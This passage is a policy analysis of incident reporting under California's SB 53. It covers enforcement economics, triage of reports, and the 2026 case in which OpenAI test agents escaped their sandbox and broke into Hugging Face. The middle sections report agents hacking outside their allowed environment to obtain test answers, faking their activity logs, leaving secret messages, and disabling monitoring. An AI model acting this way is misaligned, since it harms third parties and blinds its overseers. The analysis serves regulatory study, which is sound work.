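A company of this size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A short delay to a major product could easily cost it more than $800,000, in which case the California fine would not make reporting worthwhile even at the higher chance of detection. Quadrupling the chance of detection quadruples the incentive to report, but moving to the percentage fine multiplies it by 600. With a $600 million fine, a detection chance of about 1 in 750 would give the company as much reason to report as California's fine does at a detection chance of 0.8. This comparison somewhat overstates the incentive under the EU fine, because 3% is a ceiling and the Commission could fine much less. It may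 also slightly understate the incentive under California's, because one cover-up could involve several violations.

Companies have even less reason to file reports if the regulator fails to recognize dangers when it examines them. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examiners who sometimes clear a guilty party by mistake. If an examiner overlooks 30% of concealed incidents, the $800,000 in the table falls to $560,000.

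These sums leave out reputation, which executives seem to care about a great deal. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) draws on interviews at large corporations that had been through public scandals. The scandals had not usually done much financial damage, but executives still regarded their own and their company's good name as a priceless asset. Suppose that being exposed for hiding an accident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business. At a detection chance of 0.2, that adds $10 million to the expected cost of silence, 50 times the $200,000 from the fine. Reputation can also discourage reporting if the company expects the report to leak, so confidentiality has some value.

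Legal liability can also either discourage or encourage reporting. A report may give an injured person evidence for a lawsuit, but a court may award larger damages if it finds that the developer covered up the harm. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger.

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that many offenders stay silent in practice. The reward for confessing may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not realize they have broken a rule, and some know they are unlikely to be caught. The last explanation seems especially relevant to an incident inside an AI company, which may hold the only records.

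### Making small fines go further

The table also treats each decision to report as a single event, but a regulator and a developer will deal with each other for years. The regulator can therefore make a small fine a stronger deterrent by taking past violations into account.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalties were low compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied with environmental law much of the time. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offered an explanation. In the paper's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects the ordinary group rarely and treats violations there leniently, but moves any violator it catches into a target group, which faces frequent inspections and full fines for violations. A firm can leave the target group only by passing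 an inspection.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives the general condition for a firm to comply. If the ordinary group pays no fines and one passed inspection always earns release from the target group, a firm there complies when its yearly cost of compliance, c, satisfies

c ≤ p₂K × [1 + βp₂ / (1 − β(1 − p₁))]

Here K is the fine, p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of inspection in the ordinary and target groups, and β is the value today of a dollar next year. One year's expected fine in the target group is p₂K, and the prospect of leaving that group multiplies it by the factor in brackets.

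Suppose the fine is $1 million, the annual chance of inspection is 0.1 in the ordinary group and 0.5 in the target group, and β is 0.9. The expected fine in the target group is $500,000 a year, but a firm there will spend up to about $1.68 million a year to comply. A firm whose compliance costs $1.5 million a year would not comply just to avoid a $1 million fine, even if it were inspected every year. But it will comply in the target group, because passing one inspection returns it to the ordinary group, where it can stop complying and save $1.5 million a year until an inspector catches it, after ten years on average.

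The drawback is that the firm in this example breaks the rule for the five-sixths of the time it spends outside the target group. Friesen shows that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A regulator could accept violations that involve late paperwork or incomplete reports, but hardly those that involve safeguards against a catastrophe, since the first violation it tolerates might cause one.

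Raymond (1999), in a paper also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results rely heavily on two assumptions, that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold if the regulator is uncertain about those costs. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) provides a good answer to this objection, at least for air pollution. Its model, fitted to records of more than 100,000 American industrial plants, allows plants to have different costs that the regulator can't observe. Differences between firms can favor escalation, because plants with low costs fix a problem at the first sign of trouble while others wait until the pressure increases.

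The EPA's version of the target group is "high priority violator" status. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that was put in this category after a wrongly closed valve led to a leak in 2011. A smaller release in 2012 was similar to ones from before the leak, but it drew twice the fine. The plant made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013. In the paper's simulations, ending this kind of escalation would increase pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519% to keep pollution constant without it. These results come from a model rather than a trial, but they rebut the complaint that leverage works only among identical firms.

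*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. The original puzzle also has other possible explanations. The economics paper *Regulatory dealing* suggests that the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, and Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention researchers outside economics who emphasize social norms and corporate culture.

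Official records may overstate how many firms comply. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, notes that agencies usually classify a firm as compliant unless they can show otherwise. He cites a 1979 government report which estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. A regulator of AI developers could make the same mistake if it took a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

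Under a scheme like Harrington's, any frontier AI developer that had filed late or left out important facts would face closer checks. New York and Illinois adopt a small part of this idea by tripling the maximum fine after a first violation. But in the model, most of the incentive to comply comes from inspection, and Cal OES does not inspect developers.

### Why persuasion needs a credible threat

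Harrington's regulator has only two levels of severity, while Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a series of them, arranged in an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves to a warning letter if that fails, then to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a license and finally permanent revocation. The pyramid narrows toward the top because the regulator should rarely need the harshest sanctions. The regulator follows a "tit for tat" strategy, cooperating first, punishing a firm that takes advantage, and forgiving the firm once it reforms.

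Starting with punishment is expensive, keeps inspectors in court when they could be inspecting, and can insult people who were already trying to behave well. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an American wartime price official's estimate that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was believable. Friendly inspectors also learn more from the people they inspect. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take inspectors aside to show them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. A regulator that relies on reports particularly needs this kind of help from insiders.

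Persuasion works as a first step only if firms believe that the regulator can escalate to harsher penalties. A single drastic power isn't enough. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, it won't do so over a minor violation, and the station knows it. Weak powers also fail, because a firm can gain more by breaking the rules than it would lose from the maximum penalty. California's fine seems too small in this way for the largest companies.

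Ayres and Braithwaite found some support for their theory in a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. It identified a group of "benign big guns", such as the central bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. The finding is consistent with the theory that strong powers make gentle methods effective, but an agency that industry has captured might also leave its powers unused.

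Ayres and Braithwaite also propose a pyramid of regulatory strategies for a whole industry, rising from self-regulation to direct government commands. At one of the middle levels, "enforced self-regulation", each company writes its own rules and the state punishes violations. This closely resembles SB 53, except that Ayres and Braithwaite would require a public body to approve the rules first, while California doesn't require any official to approve a developer's safety framework.

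Etienne, in a critique published by the London School of Economics, points out that responsive regulation presumes a skilled and resourceful regulator, able and willing to use its discretion and judgment well to push firms into compliance. An emergency-management office with little expertise in AI may not be such a regulator. Braithwaite's online guide to the theory, *Responsive regulation*, offers a partial answer, a pyramid of "networked escalation" in which a regulator too weak to confront a powerful corporation alone brings in other organizations to add their pressure. He also lists later studies as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, although he selected these studies himself.

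Networked escalation would be difficult under the state AI laws because potential allies outside government can't see the incident reports. Other officials can see them if the regulator passes them on. In California, the optional transfer of reports from Cal OES to the Attorney General is therefore the only link between the bottom of the enforcement pyramid and the one penalty above it.

Tit for tat also works only if the regulator and the firm will meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. AI developers usually face the regulator repeatedly because they keep releasing models, but an irreversible accident would end the game early. Ayres and Braithwaite think the state can punish first only for the most serious offenses. Concealing a catastrophic danger would presumably be one of them, so a regulator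 might reasonably respond to it by starting higher up the enforcement pyramid.

### Finding five serious reports among 200

Before a regulator can persuade or threaten anyone, someone has to identify the serious reports. Suppose, again for illustration, that 200 reports arrive in a year, five of them describe a serious danger, and a reviewer flags 80% of the serious reports and 10% of the others. The reviewer then flags four serious reports and about 20 harmless ones. Only about one in six flagged reports is serious, even though the reviewer judges most reports correctly, because harmless reports greatly outnumber serious ones.

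The sensible response to a flag like this is a second, more detailed check. The flag alone doesn't justify a formal investigation, but it would be a mistake to ignore the flags, as a tired official might start to do after the fifth or sixth false alarm. If a first reading takes two hours and a detailed check takes 40, reading all 200 reports and checking the 24 that were flagged takes 1,360 hours, less than one employee's working year. Checking all 200 in detail would take 8,000 hours, more than four working years. If the second stage confirms 90% of the serious cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, about five reports remain, and roughly four of them are serious. A demanding letter or an investigation is then easy to justify.

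The second stage works this well only if it uses new evidence. A checker who rereads the same short statement from the developer will probably repeat the first reader's mistakes. The checker needs logs, test results or a conversation with the engineers involved, so the regulator needs the power to ask for them and staff who can understand them.

A second stage also can't catch the serious report that the first reader missed, which is among 176 that nobody flagged. One option is to have two people read everything and to check any report that either of them flags. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 96% of the serious reports, but they would flag about 42 reports and the process would take nearly 2,500 hours of work. Another option is to check a random sample of the reports that nobody flagged. A sample of 18 would have only about a 10% chance of including the missed report,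 but over several years the samples would show how much the readers were overlooking.

Suppose a broader reporting rule brings in 1,000 reports, of which ten are serious. By the same arithmetic, an office with one reader per report flags eight serious reports and 99 harmless ones. It catches twice as many dangers as before but needs almost five times as many hours. A legislature that broadens the rule without adding staff could easily end up with fewer corrections. If only ten reports arrive in a year, the office can check every one in detail in 400 hours and doesn't need triage.

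Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a way to judge whether this paperwork is worthwhile. Self-reporting saves the cost of some inspections but adds the cost of processing reports. If the authority would otherwise inspect a fifth of all firms, self-reporting saves money as long as an inspection costs more than four times as much as handling a report. A proper inspection of a frontier model would almost certainly cost more than that.

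Firms can make themselves harder to inspect, for example by setting up clean, redundant parts of a plant for inspectors to sample. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage this sort of evasion, while more thorough ones encourage firms to become more transparent. A developer could respond to frequent, shallow checks in a similar way, by keeping fewer records or arranging them to look reassuring. If so, a regulator with a fixed budget would do better to check fewer claims each year and examine each one more closely.

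## What happened in the first year of California's law

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies, journalists and outside researchers have published much about that year's AI incidents, but very little is public about what Cal OES did.

### What is known about Cal OES's work

Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, invites confidential submission of incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, describes the center as the state's hub for sharing cyber threat intelligence and coordinating the response to attacks. That makes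 it a sensible place to send a report about a hacking model, but a less obvious place to send one about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The page does not give the number of filings received, or the number and training of the people who read them. The author list in Ziosi shows that one member of the writing group has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES, so the agency may have hired some expertise. But that report was published in November 2026, more than ten months after the duty to review began, and it still treats the triage of incident information as a choice California has to make.

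Governor Newsom announced a new AI group within the cybersecurity center on August 10. Company witnesses told legislators that day that the group's job is to help defend public agencies and infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. That is different work from assessing developers' filings. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager also said that her company was "deeply partnered" with the California Department of Technology, which uses Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. That department advises the Legislature on which developers SB 53 should cover. The partnership may well improve the state's safety, but it also makes the state a customer of a company it oversees.

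Legislators don't seem to know much more than the public does. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She added that when the Legislature passed SB 53, no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report.

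There is no public count of the incident reports that Cal OES has received, reviewed or passed on. There is no public count of internal-use summaries either. The law's default schedule is one summary every three months, so a large developer following it would have had to submit three or four by the end of the year. But developers may set a different schedule, and nobody outside the state government can check whether the summaries arrived.

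If the published count of incident reports is zero, it would not show whether nothing reportable happened, developers failed to notice incidents, or they noticed incidents but did not report them.

The first annual report, due from January 1, 2027, may not reveal much. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the incident reports that reach legislators and the governor may contain redactions. The law also bars Cal OES from including anything in the annual report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security (statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The report could also leave out the year's best-known AI incident, because under the state's reading of the law it was not a critical safety incident.

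### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure their ability accurately, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction) in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

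The briefing paper for legislators dates the agents' activity on the open internet to July 9–13 and counts 17,600 actions. The break-in at Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could leave each other notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

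Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on July 21. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. The names of those authorities and the dates of contact are not public.

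It is harder to say when OpenAI should have known. The company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. It gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to investigate, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is valuable evidence about what the agents did, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether OpenAI ignored a warning, because the terms of access excluded that question.

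The first of the six steps from a dangerous event to a correction, noticing the event, failed because it happened late. The victim's monitoring, rather than OpenAI's, stopped the agents, and OpenAI made the connection within about eight days of the last recorded activity. The process then ended at the second step, the legal definition of a reportable event. If the event was not reportable, OpenAI had no duty to file a report and Cal OES had no duty to review one, so the remaining steps never took place.

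A duty to report would not have stopped this attack, which was over before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If the law had covered the attack and the 15 days had run from July 21, the report would have been due on August 5, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. A duty to report the irregular activity in May might have mattered more, because an official could then have asked about the test environment two months before the attack.

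### Whether the law covered it

Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but explains little, since nobody had proposed that. In these remarks, neither of them went through the four parts of the definition.

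The parts on tampering with model weights and on loss of control are easy to rule out, because both require a death or injury and none has been reported from the attack.

It is less clear whether the attack meets the part about harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." It was a kind of event the act covers, an autonomous cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the exclusions as publicly available information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. None of them applies here. The obstacle is the scale of the harm. If a risk materializes only when losses pass the act's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, the exposure of five datasets falls far short. If it materializes when the dangerous kind of event takes place, someone would have to show that this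 attack could foreseeably have led to losses on that scale. That would be hard to show, even though many companies download software and models from Hugging Face.

The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside certain evaluations and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

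There is a decent argument that the attack met all of these conditions. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages, which looks like deception aimed at whoever was watching. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local likewise describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED mentions a case that fits the exclusion much better. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test system and sent a message, which is what a researcher had asked it to attempt. (It then went on to reach the wider internet, so even that case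 isn't perfectly clean.)

The condition about increased risk is the hardest to establish. The agents were trying to get test answers, and a skeptic could argue that cheating on an exam is far from catastrophic. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get past technical safeguards, coordinate with one another without permission and do dangerous things on their own initiative. That view is hard to reconcile with a claim that the attack demonstrated no material increase in risk.

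The state was right about two parts of the definition and probably right about a third, but its position on the deception clause was doubtful. Timing may partly explain this, since Snow spoke on August 10 and the METR report, with its evidence about the logs, came out in late August. The office also had no express power to demand the logs. Even so, nothing in the spokesperson's later statement suggests that anyone at Cal OES reconsidered the question once the evidence was available.

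People seem to have largely forgotten the deception clause. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a February guide for companies, lists it with the other three parts. The Legislature's briefing paper for the August hearing omits it and says that developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* also omit it.

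Developers initially decide for themselves whether to file a report, so any company whose agents break into somebody else's systems during a test can now cite the state's public position as a reason not to. New York's law uses almost the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would make no difference to an event like this one. Under the European Code of Practice, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt, and the attack would probably have qualified if the Code applied to the models involved.

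A later event fits the deception clause better than the July attack does. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Internal deployment is ordinary use and not an evaluation, so the main objection to applying the clause to the July attack does not apply here. Applying the clause would still require showing that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Whether OpenAI reported this to Cal OES is confidential.

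Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. His claim has some support in that bill, whose definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. The definition did not require an injury, but it did require a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so the argument about catastrophic risk would have come up under SB 1047 as well. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By then, OpenAI had already asked for the act to be amended "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen the reporting duty.

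### Other incidents, and how long they took to surface

The attack on Hugging Face became public unusually quickly. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, other escapes by AI agents often became known weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only because independent researchers had found them.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
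|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face; OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21 |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |

The delay was three days in the first case and three months or more for the German website and the oldest of Anthropic's break-ins (Anadolu Agency reported in July that these dated back to April). In the first case, Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and had its own reasons to announce the break-in. When the victim doesn't notice, the public has to wait for the developer or a journalist to disclose it. Governments can also wait a long time. A June incident involving an Australian Medicare portal came to light in August and reached the Australian government in September.

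After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 logs from its own tests and found three incidents it had previously missed. In each, someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations while treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's witness told legislators that no customer data was affected, and that the company had halted the testing, notified the organizations and brought in an outside group to review the incidents. None of the incidents appears reportable under SB 53, even on a broad reading, because nobody was hurt and the models had not deceived anyone at Anthropic.

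Three cases in 141,000 logs is one in 47,000. If each case occupied a single log, an inspector who read 1,000 logs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them, and would have needed to read about 29,000 for a 50 percent chance. Random checks by a regulator are unlikely to find events this rare unless software can search the logs. The developer can search all the logs but needs a reason to do so.

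Because OpenAI's statement was public, it led Anthropic to check its own records and, nine days later, disclose what it found. A confidential report to Cal OES could have had that effect only if Cal OES had chosen to warn other developers, which SB 53 doesn't require. This is good evidence for publishing incidents, although it comes from a single case, and Anthropic could expect to look better if it found its own failures than if a journalist did.

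The list is certainly incomplete. The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it had disclosed another escape, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Lau and colleagues note that the July agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company, which became public only when Reuters reported it. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures of this sort, and KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. By early September the public had learned that a Meta system had also broken into an outside organization.

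These few cases show that agents can escape a leading developer's tests, that an outsider can notice first, and that the state can interpret its law as not covering the result. They can't establish how often such events happen or which company is safest. Companies that search their logs and publish what they find will have the longest lists, so a count of known incidents could easily make the most careful developer look like the worst. The cases also can't show whether SB 53 prevented accidents by pushing companies to write down their safety procedures. Nearly all of them are break-ins that began in tests, so they provide little evidence of how the law would handle a danger from biological weapons.

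### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2025, before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General, because the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The prediction held up well, at least for the media and the Attorney General. (If any whistleblowers came forward, that isn't public.)

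Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 71 days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21. On November 16, 47 days after the subpoena, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are jointly demanding answers from the company. Pennsylvania has no law like SB 53, which suggests that these demands depend little on having one.

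Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping and misusing other people's systems. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to his office, OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including alleged access to government databases holding sensitive health information. No court has tested any of these allegations.

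The complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Vanguard USA also attributes "at least 80" to the Attorney General's office, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta on "80 known incidents". Neither gives the figure of 27, so it is less well supported.

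If both numbers are right, the public knew about a third of the incidents at most. That would be a serious gap, but it is unclear what the 80 have in common. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and an agent that broke into a hospital's records might each count as one loss of control. OpenAI may also have discovered some of the undisclosed incidents only when it reviewed past activity, as happened at Anthropic. In September OpenAI published a new policy for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Leaving out 53 of them would have been hard to reconcile with that standard. Neither number shows that OpenAI broke SB 53. If the state's reading is correct, the act may not have required a report on any of the 80.

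The illustrative calculation in the previous section assumed that the law made half of all noticed events reportable. Under that assumption, about 4 percent of events ended in a correction. If only one event in 80 is reportable and the other assumptions stay the same, the share of events corrected falls to about 0.1 percent. If Cal OES also had to read every report, the share would rise to only 0.2 percent.

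OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. His first point is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, but it is a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI misled the public. His reported statement does not address the 80 or the 27.

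The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint, as reported by the news site CyberScoop and repeated by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem remains unknown. If that is accurate, even an office that can compel evidence, which Cal OES cannot do, has so far obtained a count of incidents but not the details needed to judge them.

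The suit relies on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California has used it before against makers of lead paint. Neither requires the state to show that an event was a critical safety incident. None of the accounts by Xinhua, Reuters, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times mentions a claim under SB 53. The unfair-competition count could still include an alleged SB 53 violation, because the statute's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws.

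SB 53 seems to fit part of the case, since it bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. One likely reason to prefer the older laws is that the state would not have to prove that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk as the act defines it, or overcome the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Another is that SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from its conduct.

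The fines alone would be unlikely to change much. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. The total could be far higher, because California courts can count each misleading communication to the public separately. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than either sum. It would be the first binding correction to result from the July attack, but the state would have to win first, which could take years.

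### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

Federal investigations have produced less so far. The Federal Trade Commission and the Senate have opened their own probes, but Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Congress may soon be better able to obtain such records. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Committee chairs, unlike individual members, can usually issue subpoenas. It is not yet clear which committees would lead, because some of the new chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

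The European Commission started from a stronger position. It gained its full enforcement powers over AI companies on August 2, less than two weeks after OpenAI came forward (Hendrix, 2026, *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*). It sent its first information requests that month. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident report to send a request, so it can ask about a test that went wrong even if the developer has decided that nothing reportable happened.

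## What inquiries found in older reporting regimes

SB 53's record covers only one year, and most of it is confidential. Other laws have required companies to file safety or financial information for decades. After the worst failures under those laws, legislators and inspectors general read the regulators' internal files and interviewed their staff. The resulting reports show which of the six steps from an event to a correction went wrong, in far more detail than is yet available for California.

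### Enron's unread annual reports

Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, then the largest American company to do so. It had kept billions of dollars of debt and possible losses out of its accounts. Like every listed company in the United States, it filed an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can question companies about their filings. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, for the committee's report *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), asked the SEC about its dealings with Enron over ten years, interviewed SEC officials and outside experts, and read documents Enron produced under subpoena. They found that the SEC had not reviewed Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000.

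The SEC reviewed only a small share of annual reports, though nobody there had broken a rule. About 250 lawyers and accountants were responsible for the filings of more than 17,000 companies, and they gave priority to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. In fiscal year 2001 they reviewed the financial statements in 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16%. About 53% of companies had gone three years without a review of an annual report. Many reports did not go through the quick screening that selects filings for review.

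The SEC aimed to review every company once every three years, but even meeting that goal would not have required another review of Enron before its bankruptcy. The SEC counted the three years from the end of the previous review, and it had finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999. The next review was therefore due in early 2002, about two months after the bankruptcy. In the meantime, Enron had turned from a pipeline business into a trading business and become one of the fastest-growing companies in the country.

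Enron's later reports would have given a reader reason to ask questions. Footnote 16 of the 2000 report described deals with an unnamed "related party", which was a partnership controlled by Enron's chief financial officer. In one deal, Enron sold unused fiber-optic capacity for $100 million and booked $67 million of that as profit. The buyer accepted the price because Enron had promised to cover any losses to the buyer's investors. That report reached the SEC just eight months before the bankruptcy, and the committee's staff concede that a review would probably only have hastened the collapse. But the 1999 report, filed 20 months before the bankruptcy, had an earlier version of the footnote that named the partnerships and disclosed that a senior officer controlled two of them.

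The SEC might not have got honest answers from Enron. Its reviewers did what one of them called a "desk audit", which checks whether a filing is complete and clear but does not test the numbers. Enron's 1997 accounts already contained false figures, but when the SEC reviewed them it sent Enron 15 comments, few of which had much to do with the fraud, even in hindsight. Reading the later reports would have given the SEC a chance to find the fraud, but it would have needed to investigate further to do so.

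Enron also gives reason to doubt that publication can make up for a weak regulator. Its annual reports were public, and investors had a lot of money at stake. Yet all 15 analysts who covered the company at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when news of its misconduct first broke. Many of their employers wanted Enron's investment-banking business. Some readers without that conflict did better. One large pension investor avoided Enron in its actively managed funds as early as 1998 because the filings were so complicated, and a small research firm picked the company out using screening software. Outside scrutiny of AI developers' safety frameworks could be similarly uneven, since some of the people best able to judge those frameworks are employed by the developers or hope to be.

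The SEC also failed to follow up on its decisions. In 1992 it let an Enron subsidiary book the expected profits of long-term gas contracts on the day it signed them, on condition that the company valued the contracts using market prices or other objective data. The committee's staff thought these conditions were right and might have prevented some of the later abuses. But the SEC had no procedure for checking whether Enron met them, and never intended to check.

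Congress responded quickly. Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002, requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. The review must include the company's financial statement, according to the text in LegalFix's *§ 7266. Enhanced review of periodic disclosures by issuers*. To decide which companies to review sooner, the SEC must consider six factors, which Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) reproduces:

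- whether the company has issued a material restatement of its financial results;
- whether its share price is much more volatile than other companies' prices;
- whether it is among the largest companies by market value;
- whether it is an emerging company with an unusual ratio of share price to earnings;
- whether its operations significantly affect an important sector of the economy;
- anything else the SEC considers relevant.

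The three-year minimum alone would not have helped with Enron, for the reason already given, but the risk factors might have. Enron was one of the largest companies in the country and dominated energy trading, so it met at least two of them years before it failed. The most obvious warning sign on the list, a restatement, came only weeks before the bankruptcy. However, the SEC only has to "consider" these factors, so it could still legally wait until the third year to review a company like Enron.

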